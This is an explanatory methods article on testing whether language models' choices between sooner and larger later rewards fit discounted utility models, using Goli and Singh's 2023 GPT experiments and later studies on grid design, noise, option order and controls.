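# Testing whether language model choices between sooner and later rewards fit discounted utility models

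## Discounted utility and what it means to rationalise choices

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. Economists and psychologists study it mostly by asking whether someone would prefer a smaller reward soon (the sooner option) or a larger reward later (the later option). They vary the amounts and dates, then use the answers to estimate a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a reward loses value the longer it is delayed. Researchers studied people and animals this way for decades, and since 2023 they have put the same questions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

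Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between rewards such as 1,000 tokens in one month and 1,250 tokens in thirteen months. (The tokens are an invented currency, which kept the question the same across 22 languages.) The later option pays 25% more and comes a year after the sooner one. Suppose the language model takes the 1,000 tokens. Concluding that its discount rate is above 25% a year assumes that some rule for weighting future rewards produced the answer, and that the same rule holds for other amounts and dates. One answer can't establish either assumption. If both are true, the language model should also prefer 1,000 tokens in one month to 1,118 tokens in seven months or 1,953 tokens in 37 months, because those offers grow at 25% a year too. Researchers therefore need to test whether any such rule could have produced the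 answers before they estimate the rate.

### Three discount functions

The usual candidates for the rule all derive from the discounted utility model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes a form of the model in which a chooser values a plan by multiplying the utility of each period by a weight that depends on how far off the period is, then adding up the products. The discount function gives the weight for each delay. When each option is a single payment, the sum has one term, so the chooser takes the option with the larger product of weight and utility.

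Earlier economists had explained patience by several separate motives, including self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. Samuelson's formula combined these into one number. He had little faith in it as psychology, and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson wanted to measure utility and used choices over time as a means to do so, and that discounting was not his subject. Economists still adopted the formula, which Frederick and colleagues attribute to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest.

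For the moment let utility equal the amount, so that 2,000 tokens are worth exactly twice 1,000. With t for the time in years until a reward arrives, the three standard discount functions are these:

- Exponential discounting, Samuelson's own version, gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delta)^t. Weight falls by the same proportion in every year, and delta is the discount rate. At a delta of 200%, a token due in a year is worth a third of a token today.
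- Hyperbolic discounting gives it the weight 1/(1 + kt). Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, credits this form to the psychologist James Mazur (1987). Here the discount rate is itself a function of time: as Takahashi (2011), in *Theoretical frameworks for neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice*, derives, it equals k/(1 + kt), which is highest for the immediate future and shrinks from there.
- Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives a reward today the weight 1 and any later reward the weight beta/(1 + delta)^t, with beta below 1. Beta is a single extra markdown on everything that is not immediate. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the form in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and behavioural economists mostly know it from David Laibson's work of 1997.

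An exponential chooser with a delta of 25%, a hyperbolic chooser with a k of 0.25, and a quasi-hyperbolic chooser with a beta of 0.9 and a delta of 12.5% all value 1,000 tokens due in a year at 800 tokens today. They disagree about the value of 1,000 tokens due at almost any other date.

| 1,000 tokens arriving | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| today | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
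| in one month | 982 | 980 | 891 |
| in one year | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| in two years | 640 | 667 | 711 |
| in ten years | 107 | 286 | 277 |

The quasi-hyperbolic chooser cuts the value of any delayed reward by a tenth, then discounts at a low rate for each further year of delay. The hyperbolic chooser discounts like the exponential one at first, but its discount rate falls to about 7% by the tenth year. A researcher who only offered choices between a reward today and a reward one year from today could not tell the three choosers apart.

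### The offered interest rate and the break-even rate

Amounts alone are hard to compare across delays. Is 1,118 tokens after six months a better offer than 1,953 after three years? The offered interest rate puts both on one scale. It is the yearly compound rate at which the sooner amount would grow into the later amount over the delay, so that a sooner amount r1 and an offered rate i give the later amount

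r2 = r1 × (1 + i)^(delay in years).

Goli and Singh built their questions from this formula. They fixed the sooner option at 1,000 tokens in one month, chose nine delays from one month to 36 and seven annual rates from 5% to 200%, and computed the later amount for each of the 63 combinations. They dropped fractions of a token, which has a small effect at the shortest delay, where the 1,007 tokens offered for a 10% annual rate represent growth of about 8.7% a year.

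The break-even rate is the offered interest rate at which a chooser is indifferent between the two options. The underlying rule is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than its weight falls, and *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) finds the same rule in economics, evolutionary biology and machine learning. For an exponential chooser, the two options are equally good when r1/(1 + delta)^t1 = r2/(1 + delta)^t2, where t1 and t2 are the payment dates. Substituting the formula for r2 gives i = delta, so the break-even rate equals the discount rate whatever the delay and whatever the front-end delay (the time between today and the sooner payment).

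The other two functions have no such constant. In the opening question, which has a front-end delay of one month, the table's exponential chooser breaks even at 25%, the hyperbolic chooser at 24.5% and the quasi-hyperbolic chooser at 12.5%. The exponential chooser is therefore indifferent, the hyperbolic chooser narrowly prefers the later option, and the quasi-hyperbolic chooser strongly prefers it. The quasi-hyperbolic rate is lower because neither payment is immediate, so beta reduces the value of both by the same factor and cancels out. If the sooner payment is moved to today, all three choosers break even at 25%. Break-even rates also change with the delay, and they change differently for each function, which can eventually be used to tell the functions apart.

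### Rationalising a set of choices

To rationalise a set of choices is to find a utility model, from a specified class, that yields those choices. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, define the term for a list of pairs of alternatives, each labelled with the alternative chosen. A class of models rationalises the list if a single model in the class, with fixed parameters, yields every label. Dziewulski (2015), in *Revealed time-preference*, works with dated rewards and asks for a function that gives each chosen option at least as much value as the rejected one. A function that gives every option the same value would meet this condition whatever the choices were, so Dziewulski also requires value to rise strictly with the reward and fall strictly with the delay.

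For an exponential chooser whose value is linear in money, the definition can be checked by hand. The chooser can take the later option at an offered rate i only if delta is at most i, and can refuse it only if delta is at least i. Delta must therefore lie between the highest rate refused and the lowest rate accepted. Such a delta exists exactly when no refused rate exceeds an accepted one, regardless of the delays.

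Here are five questions from Goli and Singh's grid, each set against 1,000 tokens in one month, with answers from two invented choosers.

| Later option | Offered rate | First chooser | Second chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 in 4 months | 10% | sooner | sooner |
| 1,250 in 13 months | 25% | sooner | sooner |
| 3,375 in 37 months | 50% | later | later |
| 1,047 in 2 months | 75% | later | sooner |
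| 1,414 in 7 months | 100% | later | later |

The first chooser passes because any delta from 25% to 50% accounts for all five answers. The second chooser differs in one answer and fails, because accepting 50% requires a delta of at most 50% while refusing 75% requires a delta of at least 75%. A researcher could still average over the second chooser's answers and report a rate, but no exponential chooser with linear value would have given those answers.

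Choices that don't fit one class of models may still fit another, though. A hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.7 gives exactly the second set of answers. It values the sooner option at 945 tokens today and the five later options, in table order, at 830, 711, 1,069, 938 and 1,004, so it takes the third and the fifth. It refuses the 75% offered over one month but accepts the 50% offered over three years, as one would expect from a discount rate that starts high and declines.

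An exponential chooser can also account for the second set if value need not be linear. For example, delta could be 45%, with 1,047 tokens valued at only 1,030 and every other amount at face value. Dziewulski proves more generally that if every question in an experiment shares one fixed option, and the answers fit some function that rises with reward and falls with delay, then they fit any discount function, given a suitable utility function. Goli and Singh's grid has this design, with 1,000 tokens in one month in all 63 cells, and so do several well-known experiments on people. Such a grid can distinguish between discount functions only if utility is restricted.

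The size of the rate depends on the same restriction. Raising both the utility and the discount function to the same power changes no comparison, so a chooser with linear value and a discount rate of 25% makes the same choices as one who values money by its square root and discounts at 11.8%. In statistical terms, delta is not identified (the data cannot determine it) until someone fixes the utility function. In Cheung's example, a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow may dislike waiting or may get little from a second apple, but a researcher who assumes linear value will attribute the whole preference to impatience. How much this matters for money is in dispute. By Cheung's account, researchers who infer the utility function from choices between gambles find much lower discount rates, while those who measure it from choices over time find it close to linear. The break-even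 rate avoids this problem because one can read it off the choices without assuming anything about utility.

People often fail the strict test. Dziewulski applied it to 178 adults, 134 of them with an alcohol, cocaine or heroin problem, who had each answered 27 questions offering money now or more money later. Of the 134 million possible patterns of answers, only 13,013 fit any function that rises with reward and falls with delay, yet 146 of the 178 people gave one of them. When Dziewulski restricted utility to powers of the amount, only 67 people fitted a discount function whose rate falls or stays level with time, and only 39 fitted an exponential one. Allowing powers is no more permissive than requiring linear value because, as the last paragraph argued, taking the matching root restores linear value and changes only the discount function's parameters. Leaving out up to two of each person's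 27 answers raised both figures above 150, so most people were within two answers of fitting exponential discounting.

### Monotonicity and stationarity

The tests rely on two properties. The first is monotonicity in the reward, which means that raising the later amount while keeping the dates fixed never makes the later option less attractive. All three discount functions guarantee this because each multiplies the amount by a positive weight. If a chooser takes 1,250 tokens in thirteen months over 1,000 in one month, but then takes the 1,000 when the later amount rises to 1,500, no discount function can rationalise those choices, and neither can any utility function that rises with the amount. Monotonicity can therefore be tested without first choosing a theory of discounting.

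Stationarity distinguishes exponential discounting. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) defines it to mean that the ranking of two dated payments depends on the amounts and the time between them, and stays the same when both payments move by an equal interval. Takahashi gives the standard counterexample. Many people would choose one cup of coffee now over two cups tomorrow, but two cups in a year and a day over one cup in a year, even though the larger reward comes one day later in both cases.

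The choosers from the first table differ on this point when offered 1,000 tokens or 1,200 a year later. The exponential chooser, with a discount rate of 25%, takes the 1,000 whether it comes today or in ten years, because postponing both payments multiplies both values by the same factor. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser takes the 1,000 if it is available today, since it values the 1,200 at 960. If both payments are postponed by a month, it values them at 891 and 951 and waits for the larger one. The hyperbolic chooser also switches to the larger payment, but only once the front-end delay exceeds a year.

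With some further conditions, stationarity also implies exponential discounting. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, made stationarity one of a few simple postulates about consumption over an infinite future and derived impatience from them. For single dated rewards, Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982) showed that preferences have an exponential representation if the chooser ranks all dated rewards consistently and without jumps, prefers more to less and sooner to later, and satisfies stationarity. A violation of stationarity therefore counts against exponential discounting under every utility function, which no single estimate of delta could do.

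Stationarity concerns choices made on one occasion, whereas time consistency requires that a chooser who plans today to wait will still want to wait when the day comes. Halevy shows that the two coincide only if preferences do not change with the calendar. In classroom experiments with students at the University of British Columbia, about half of those whose choices were inconsistent over time had stationary preferences. Questions asked in a single session, as in Goli and Singh's experiment, can therefore test stationarity but not time consistency.

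### Answers as frequencies

Everything so far assumes one answer to each question, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Goli and Singh left the temperature at its default of 1, cleared the conversation after every answer, and asked each question in each language 100 times with GPT-3.5 and 10 times with GPT-4. The result for each question is a later share, the fraction of answers in which the language model picks the later option.

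Strict rationalising works poorly on such data. If a language model picks the later option in 30 answers out of 100 and the sooner option in the other 70, it has chosen each over the other, and a value function can rationalise both choices only if it values the two options equally. An exponential discounter with linear value is indifferent at only one offered rate, so mixed answers at both 25% and 50% would be enough to reject exponential discounting with linear value. Sampling would cause this rejection, however the language model weights time.

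The remedy is a random utility model, in which choices are noisy and the better option is chosen more often but not always. Economists widely use such models to estimate preferences (Pennesi, 2021, *Intertemporal discrete choice*). Goli and Singh's version keeps the discount function and adds a noise parameter, mu. When mu is near zero, the better option is chosen almost every time, and as mu grows, its share falls towards half. For example, if the later option's present value is 10% higher than the sooner one's, the later option is chosen 52% of the time when mu is 1, 72% when mu is 0.1, and practically 100% when mu is 0.01.

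When choices are noisy, no single answer can refute a random utility model, so the researcher finds the discount rate and noise parameter that make all the answers together most probable, then checks how well the model fits with those values. The break-even rate still applies and is easier to observe, because it is now the offered interest rate at which the later share crosses one half. Monotonicity also still holds, in a stronger form. With the dates fixed, a higher offered rate must raise the later share under any of the three discount functions, by a lot if mu is small and by a little if mu is large.

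## Setting the questions and getting usable answers from a language model

Researchers can measure how a factor affects the share of later rewards chosen only if the questions vary that factor. If every high interest rate comes with a short delay, no analysis can separate the effect of the rate from that of the delay. Much of what the tests can show therefore depends on decisions researchers make before the first query.

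### Crossing interest rates with delays

The Kirby questionnaire, a set of 27 choices that psychologists often give to people, illustrates the problem. One of its least generous questions offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, and one of its most generous offers $31 today or $85 in a week. Someone who takes the $54 today but waits for the $85 may be responding to the higher rate of return or just to the shorter wait. This matters little when researchers assume hyperbolic discounting and only want to rank people by patience, but it makes the questionnaire a poor test of that assumption.

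A crossed grid, such as Goli and Singh's grid of seven rates and nine delays, pairs every rate with every delay. The researcher can then vary either one while holding the other fixed.

Some researchers cross the delay with the size of the later reward instead. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) varied the delay and the premium, the percentage by which the later amount exceeds the sooner one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared $1,000 now with 0.5 to 30 times that sum, due in one to 60 months. Such grids also separate the effect of delay from the effect of amount, but they cover interest rates unevenly. A 50% increase is a yearly rate of almost 13,000% if it takes one month and 8.4% if it takes five years. Multiples that give rates on both sides of the break-even rate at long delays may therefore not do so at short ones.

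The wording of delays should also be consistent. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) used "in 365 days" instead of "in a year" where possible, because "in a year" has calendar associations.

### A range that contains the switching point

If a language model takes the sooner option at every rate offered, the researcher learns only that its break-even rate is above the highest one. Goli and Singh stopped at 200% because earlier studies had put people's discount rates below 100%, but their estimates for GPT-4 were close to 200%. Testing newer language models requires more closely spaced low rates. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of these models and found that most switched at rates between about 4% and 12%. Goli and Singh offered only two rates in that range.

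Fish and colleagues offered $100 now against 240 later amounts, spread over delays of one month, six months, one year and five years. The steps were as small as ten cents at one month. The offers' annual compound rates reached about 80% at one month but only 20% at one year and at five years, so the grid is finely spaced but doesn't cover the same rates at every delay. When a language model's break-even rate is unknown, a sensible compromise is to space the rates closely at the low end and widely at the high end.

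Showing a whole list of offers and asking where the switch occurs takes fewer prompts. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) presented eight questions about money in one week or four weeks, and asked only for the number of the first question at which the language model would take the later option. This format assumes a single switch, so it cannot test monotonicity or reveal a language model that would accept 50% but refuse 75%. Odd answers are also hard to interpret. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same number in every trial, whatever role the prompt assigned, and a small Llama model gave scattered numbers. Separate questions would have shown whether the constant number reflected a steady preference or a stock reply.

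### Several front-end delays, including zero

Goli and Singh postponed the sooner payment by a month in every question to keep present bias, the extra pull of an immediate reward, from affecting the answers. Fish and colleagues always made the sooner payment immediate. Postponing it in every question makes beta cancel, so a quasi-hyperbolic chooser looks exponential. When the sooner payment is always immediate, beta lowers the value of every later option, but any other advantage unique to a payment today has the same effect. For example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose $100 now over $105 in a month and explained that the payer might default and that the user would have to keep track of the debt. Asking the same question with both payments postponed shows how much of the preference for the sooner payment depends on its being immediate, but not whether impatience or inconvenience caused that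 preference.

Varying the front-end delay also removes the weakness that Dziewulski's proof shows in grids with one fixed option, such as Goli and Singh's. When the date of the sooner payment varies, the questions no longer share an option, so the answers can violate stationarity.

Three front-end delays are better than two. With the payments one year apart and the sooner one due today, in one month or in one year, the hyperbolic chooser from the first table breaks even at 25%, 24.5% and 20%, and the quasi-hyperbolic chooser at 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. A fall between the first two values could come from either function, but only quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts no further fall after that.

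### The unit of payment

Tokens avoid differences between currencies, and they have no inflation or bank rate on which a language model could base its answer. But "token" is an unusual name for money, and it is also the technical term for the fragments of text that language models process. To check whether using tokens affected the results, Goli and Singh repeated the experiment in US dollars and Danish kroner, and the estimated discount rates stayed above 100%. Dollars suit a study that compares language models with people or with financial advice, but a switching point near 5% may then reflect what the language model has learned about savings accounts.

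People tend to discount large rewards at lower rates than small ones, an effect Mazyaki and colleagues cite from research on human choice. A grid can keep the sooner amount constant so that this effect does not interfere with comparisons between dates. To measure the effect, a researcher can do as *Intertemporal Preference Steering* did and multiply both amounts by the same factor, which leaves the offered rate unchanged.

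### The role given to the language model

Goli and Singh told the language model to assume it was a survey participant, which suited their aim of finding out whether GPT could stand in for human respondents. An impatient answer in this role may be a prediction about how people answer surveys, so it doesn't necessarily show what the model would choose for itself.

Fish and colleagues told the language model it was choosing for a user. *Intertemporal Preference Steering* had the user describe an offer and ask what to choose. Both prompts are closer to how people use chatbots, but they bring in assumptions about the user, such as whether they need cash soon.

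The third possibility is to have the language model choose for itself. Mazyaki and colleagues included a prompt to act as an AI agent, alongside prompts to be a human, a man, a woman, a resident of Iran or a finance minister. However, the language model receives no money and has no evident use for any. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) raises the same objection to most research on AI preferences, in which language models state what they would prefer without facing the consequences. Changing the role does not remove the objection, but the researcher can still choose the role that matches the intended conclusion and keep it fixed across the grid.

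### Refusals and the edited assistant turn

When asked to take part in a survey, GPT sometimes replied that an AI language model has no preferences. Goli and Singh avoided this by inserting a reply they had written themselves, in which the assistant agreed to participate and to pick option (1) or (2). They placed this reply after the instructions and before the question with the amounts and dates. They could do this because a language model keeps no memory between queries. The researcher's program therefore sends the whole conversation each time and can change the language model's earlier replies before sending them.

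The answers therefore describe GPT's choices after it has agreed to choose. The edited reply comes before any amounts, so this step cannot remove refusals at some interest rates and keep them at others. It may still influence the choice that follows, and it makes a later refusal less likely but not impossible. Researchers should count any remaining refusals separately for each question. Counting refusals as sooner choices will overstate impatience, and dropping them without a record may hide a pattern.

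### The order of the options

GPT models tend to favour whichever option comes first. Goli and Singh, like Fish and colleagues, therefore put the sooner option first in half of the repetitions and second in the other half. This counterbalancing keeps a preference for one position from being mistaken for patience or impatience.

Pooling answers from both orders does not make them informative, however. A language model that always picks the first option never chooses the later reward in one order and always chooses it in the other. Its pooled later share is therefore one half at every rate, which looks like indifference. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found a real case in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They offered Qwen3-4B, a small language model, $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to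 five years that only the earlier payment could meet. Qwen chose the later payment 47% to 53% of the time. The position of the options drove its answers, while the size of the reward had almost no effect. Without a deadline, its answers stayed stable when the order changed, so a check for order effects on one kind of question does not carry over to another.

Answering every question with the same letter can also distort a comparison between conditions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven language models and found that a stressful scenario raised the hyperbolic discount parameter k by 40%. When answer sets with the same letter for every question were removed, the increase was 11% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Researchers should therefore report the share of later choices for each option order before combining the two.

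### Repeated answers and temperature

Each repetition of a question should start a new conversation. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports that language models treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer, which would make their choices look noisier than they are.

Repeating a question more times gives a more precise estimate of the share of answers that choose the later reward. When the true share is one half, the standard error is 0.16 with 10 answers, 0.11 with the 20 that Fish and colleagues collected, and 0.05 with the 100 that Goli and Singh collected from GPT-3.5. Ten answers are too few to estimate the share for a single question accurately, but they are enough when a fitted model pools many questions.

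Temperature affects the noise in a predictable way. Suppose that the answer is a single fragment of text, and that the language model gives the two possible answers the scores z_later and z_sooner. At temperature T the odds of the later option are

exp((z_later − z_sooner)/T).

In Goli and Singh's random utility model, the odds of choosing the later reward over the sooner one are (V_later/V_sooner)^(1/mu), where V is present value. The language model's scores for the two answers do not depend on the temperature T, so doubling T doubles mu but does not change the offered rate at which the odds are even. At a temperature of zero, the software always returns the answer with the higher score, so repeating a question adds almost no information. Goli and Singh used a temperature of 1, as did Fish and colleagues, except that the latter could not set the temperature for OpenAI's o-series.

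If the scores are available, they give exact choice probabilities for answers made without prior reasoning, so sampling is unnecessary. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the rule by which language models generate text has the same mathematical form as a random utility model, and they estimate attitudes to risk directly from the scores. This method is less straightforward when the model reasons before answering, because each sample of reasoning leads to different scores.

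### A bare answer or reasoning first

Goli and Singh asked for the option number alone in their standard prompt. In a second version, they told GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision, then used a further query to extract the choice. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can affect the choice only if it comes first. GPT-4 was more patient in the second version, so answers from the two versions should not be pooled.

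Many newer language models reason before they reply, even when the prompt asks for only the answer. Fish and colleagues left the reasoning settings at their defaults, which were medium effort for GPT-5 and no extended thinking for the Claude models. Comparing GPT-5 with the Claude models in their results therefore partly compares reasoning settings.

One reason to allow reasoning is that it may make a model's choices more consistent. Tak and colleagues tested language models against four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), and models with reasoning enabled satisfied them more often. But this consistency does not guarantee sensible choices over time. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium to accept a longer delay, the reverse of what discounting predicts.

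### Both rewards on the same date

If the later share doesn't change with the rate, the language model may be unable to compare the amounts, or it may be able to compare them but not use them whenever the dates differ. A control question separates these explanations by offering both rewards on the same date. Both rewards then get the same discount weight, so any utility function that rises with the amount favours the larger one.

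Goli and Singh asked GPT-3.5 to choose between 1,000 tokens and one of seven larger amounts, from 1,041 to 7,376, with both rewards due on the same date. They used seven dates between two and 25 months away, 22 languages and 100 repetitions, which produced 107,800 answers. GPT-3.5 usually but not always took the larger reward. Passing this test shows only that a language model can tell which number is bigger, but a model that chooses at random has not shown that it can read the question, so researchers should not interpret its answers to the main grid.

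### A stated interest rate

The second control tests the harder skill of weighing an amount against a delay. Fish and colleagues call this the competency experiment. They kept their usual question but added that the user wanted decisions consistent with a stated annual interest rate, continuously compounded, so that each question had a right answer. The rates ran from 1% to 20% in one-point steps.

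With continuous compounding at a rate r, $100 now is worth 100 × e^(rT) after T years. At 10% over one year, the cutoff above which the later payment is the better choice is $110.52. Fish and colleagues tested the two amounts in their grid just below the cutoff and the two just above it, here $109, $110, $111 and $112. The sooner option is correct for the first two amounts, and the later option is correct for the other two.

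Questions this close to the cutoff help detect whether a language model is using a rough calculation. At 10% over five years, the cutoff is $164.87 and the amounts are $163 to $166. A model that used simple interest would put the cutoff at $150, and one that compounded once a year would put it at $161.05. Either model would choose the later option all four times and score one half, which is no better than guessing.

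The competency score is the share of correct answers, averaged over all delays and rates. Fish and colleagues obtained it for 15 of their 16 language models, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was no longer available.

| Competency score | Language models |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, o4-mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 |
| 0.99 | Claude 4.1 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| 0.98 | Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-4o |
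| 0.97 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta |
| 0.94 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain erratic choices by these language models in the main experiment. The scores measure whether a language model can follow a discounting rule, which it must be able to do before its choices can be interpreted as the product of such a rule. They don't show that it applies any discount rate when nobody states one.

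The balance of right answers between the options matters. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' deadline questions, the right answer was always the six-month payment. The smaller Claude models got nearly all of these questions right with a simple two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines. In the competency experiment, always choosing the sooner option scores about one half.

### A complete example

In the grid below, the sooner option is always 10,000 tokens and is paid today, in one month or in twelve months. The later option comes one, six, twelve or 24 months after the sooner one, at one of ten offered interest rates. The table gives the later amount, rounded to the nearest token. The rounding error is small even at the lowest rates because the sooner amount is 10,000 tokens.

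| Offered rate | 1 month later | 6 months later | 12 months later | 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,008 | 10,050 | 10,100 | 10,201 |
| 3% | 10,025 | 10,149 | 10,300 | 10,609 |
| 5% | 10,041 | 10,247 | 10,500 | 11,025 |
| 8% | 10,064 | 10,392 | 10,800 | 11,664 |
| 12% | 10,095 | 10,583 | 11,200 | 12,544 |
| 20% | 10,153 | 10,954 | 12,000 | 14,400 |
| 50% | 10,344 | 12,247 | 15,000 | 22,500 |
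| 100% | 10,595 | 14,142 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 200% | 10,959 | 17,321 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| 400% | 11,435 | 22,361 | 50,000 | 250,000 |

Three front-end delays, four delays and ten rates make 120 questions. Asking each in two orders, with ten samples per order, takes 2,400 queries. This total doesn't include the two controls, which it makes sense to run first.

The researcher tests whether choices respond to the interest rate by reading down a column, where both dates are fixed and only the later amount changes. There are 12 columns, counting each front-end delay separately, and each contains 200 answers. If the share of answers choosing the later reward stays flat or never crosses one half, the researcher cannot get a break-even rate for that pair of dates from the grid.

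Comparing break-even rates across the four delays, with the front-end delay fixed, helps separate the discount functions. Comparing them across the three front-end delays, with the delay fixed, tests stationarity. The researcher estimates the discount rate and the noise parameter from all 2,400 answers together. Comparing answers between the two orders gives a first check on whether the result depends on the format, and the researcher can extend it by rerunning the whole grid with a different role, unit or form of answer.

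## Testing whether choices respond to the interest rate

If a language model weighs rewards against delays in any ordinary way, its later share should rise down each column of the grid above, where only the later amount changes. This monotonicity test comes before any estimate of a discount rate because a rate estimated from choices that fail the test has no clear meaning.

### Why every discount function predicts a rise

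Goli and Singh turn the condition into a definition. A random utility function U gives a noisy value to a reward r arriving at time t. They call it "proper" if, for any two dates t1 and t2 and any sooner amount r1, the probability

P(U(t2, r2) > U(t1, r1))

increases with the later amount r2. They state that exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic models all meet this condition, and a short calculation confirms it. In their choice model, the odds of the later option are

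(D(t2) × r2 / (D(t1) × r1))^(1/mu),

where D is the discount function. Under all three models D depends on the dates and not on r2, so raising the later amount by 10% multiplies the odds by 1.1^(1/mu), which is above 1 for any positive mu.

The table shows how mu affects the rise for two exponential choosers with a discount rate of 75%, each offered 1,000 tokens in one month or a larger amount a year later.

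| Offered rate | Later amount | Later share, mu = 0.1 | Later share, mu = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,050 | 1% | 38% |
| 10% | 1,100 | 1% | 39% |
| 25% | 1,250 | 3% | 42% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 18% | 46% |
| 75% | 1,750 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 79% | 53% |
| 200% | 3,000 | 100% | 63% |

If the later share stays at zero, the rates offered may have been too low, so a flat column is not always a failure. A share that stays at 20% or 50% is stronger evidence of failure, because the chooser gives mixed answers at every rate and a higher rate should shift some of them to the later reward.

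The expected rise also depends on the delay. In Goli and Singh's grid, going from the lowest rate to the highest raises the later amount by only 9% at a delay of one month, from 1,004 tokens to 1,095. At a delay of three years, the same change raises it from 1,157 tokens to 27,000. If a chooser with a mu of 1 picks the later option in 22% of answers at the lowest rate, at the highest rate it would pick that option in 24% of answers at the one-month delay and 87% at the three-year delay. A flat result is therefore stronger evidence that choices don't respond to the interest rate when the delay is long.

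### GPT-3.5 in 2023

GPT-3.5 failed this test in Goli and Singh's experiment. They used the version of GPT-3.5-turbo dated 1 March 2023, so the result describes a language model that is now several generations old. They asked the full grid of questions in 22 languages, with 100 answers per question, and collected 138,600 choices.

GPT-3.5 picked the later option 22% of the time. The figure varied widely by language, from 6.6% in Russian to 37.2% in Malay, but hardly varied with the interest rate offered. GPT-3.5 was about as likely to wait for a return of 5% a year as for one of 200%. Earlier experiments had found that people change their choices when the rate rises, and GPT-4 did so in the same study.

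The response to the interest rate was weak even compared with the small effect of language. English generally requires a marker such as "will" for future events, whereas German allows the present tense. Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 2.8 percentage points less often in languages that generally require such a marker. The sample was large enough to detect this difference, yet a fortyfold increase in the interest rate produced no visible rise in choices of the later reward.

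### Why the delay has to stay fixed

To test the condition formally, Goli and Singh regressed the choice on the difference between the two rewards, measured in thousands of tokens. The slope should be positive for a proper chooser. Across all the answers it was −0.009, so each additional 1,000 tokens went with a later share about 0.9 percentage points lower, which taken at face value implies a preference for smaller rewards in GPT-3.5.

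The slope is misleading because large rewards in this grid come with long delays. The later reward exceeds the sooner one by 38 tokens on average at the one-month delay, and by 5,882 at the three-year delay. Any reluctance to wait three years therefore shows up in the slope as a dislike of large rewards.

Even a chooser that satisfies monotonicity can seem to prefer smaller rewards in such a comparison. An exponential chooser with a discount rate of 300% and a mu of 1 picks 1,095 tokens after a one-month delay in 49% of answers, but picks 3,375 tokens after a three-year delay in only 5%. It picks the larger amount less often because the interest rate on that amount, 50% a year, is much further below its discount rate than the 200% on the smaller amount, and the shortfall compounds for three years. Goli and Singh write that a proper utility function implies a positive correlation between choosing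 the later reward and the reward gap, but this holds only among questions with the same dates.

Goli and Singh dealt with the problem by adding fixed effects, which give every combination of language and delay its own average, so that the slope reflects only differences between offers with the same delay in the same language. This changed the slope to 0.001, with a standard error of 0.001, making it statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fixed effects for language alone had left it at −0.009, so the delay was responsible for the negative slope. They concluded that no proper utility function could rationalise GPT-3.5's choices.

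### How much the slope can show

The corrected slope also has a weakness. The gap between the rewards ranges from 4 to 26,000 tokens, and a straight-line regression gives most weight to the points furthest from the average. We can calculate each delay's weight from the amounts in the grid.

| Delay | Smallest and largest reward gap | Share of the weight in the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 months (six delays) | 4 to 2,000 tokens | 0.6% |
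| 18 months | 75 to 4,196 tokens | 2.2% |
| 24 months | 102 to 8,000 tokens | 8.1% |
| 36 months | 157 to 26,000 tokens | 89.1% |

The offer of 27,000 tokens alone accounts for 71% of the weight, so the regression is in effect a test of the three-year delay. At that delay, a slope of 0.001 means the later share rises by about three percentage points between the smallest and the largest offer, far less than the rise from 22% to 87% calculated above for a chooser with a mu of 1. The failure at three years is therefore convincing.

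The slope shows almost nothing about how choices respond to the interest rate at shorter delays. It would still have been 0.001 if GPT-3.5's share of later choices had climbed in equal steps from 10% at the lowest rate to 34% at the highest for every delay up to a year, and had stayed flat across rates for longer delays.

The simpler comparison of later shares by rate rules this out. Every rate appears with the same nine delays and the same 22 languages, so the averages can be compared without correction. They would have risen from 14% to 30% in the invented case, but GPT-3.5's stayed roughly level. Averages could still stay level if the later share rose with the rate at some delays and fell at others.

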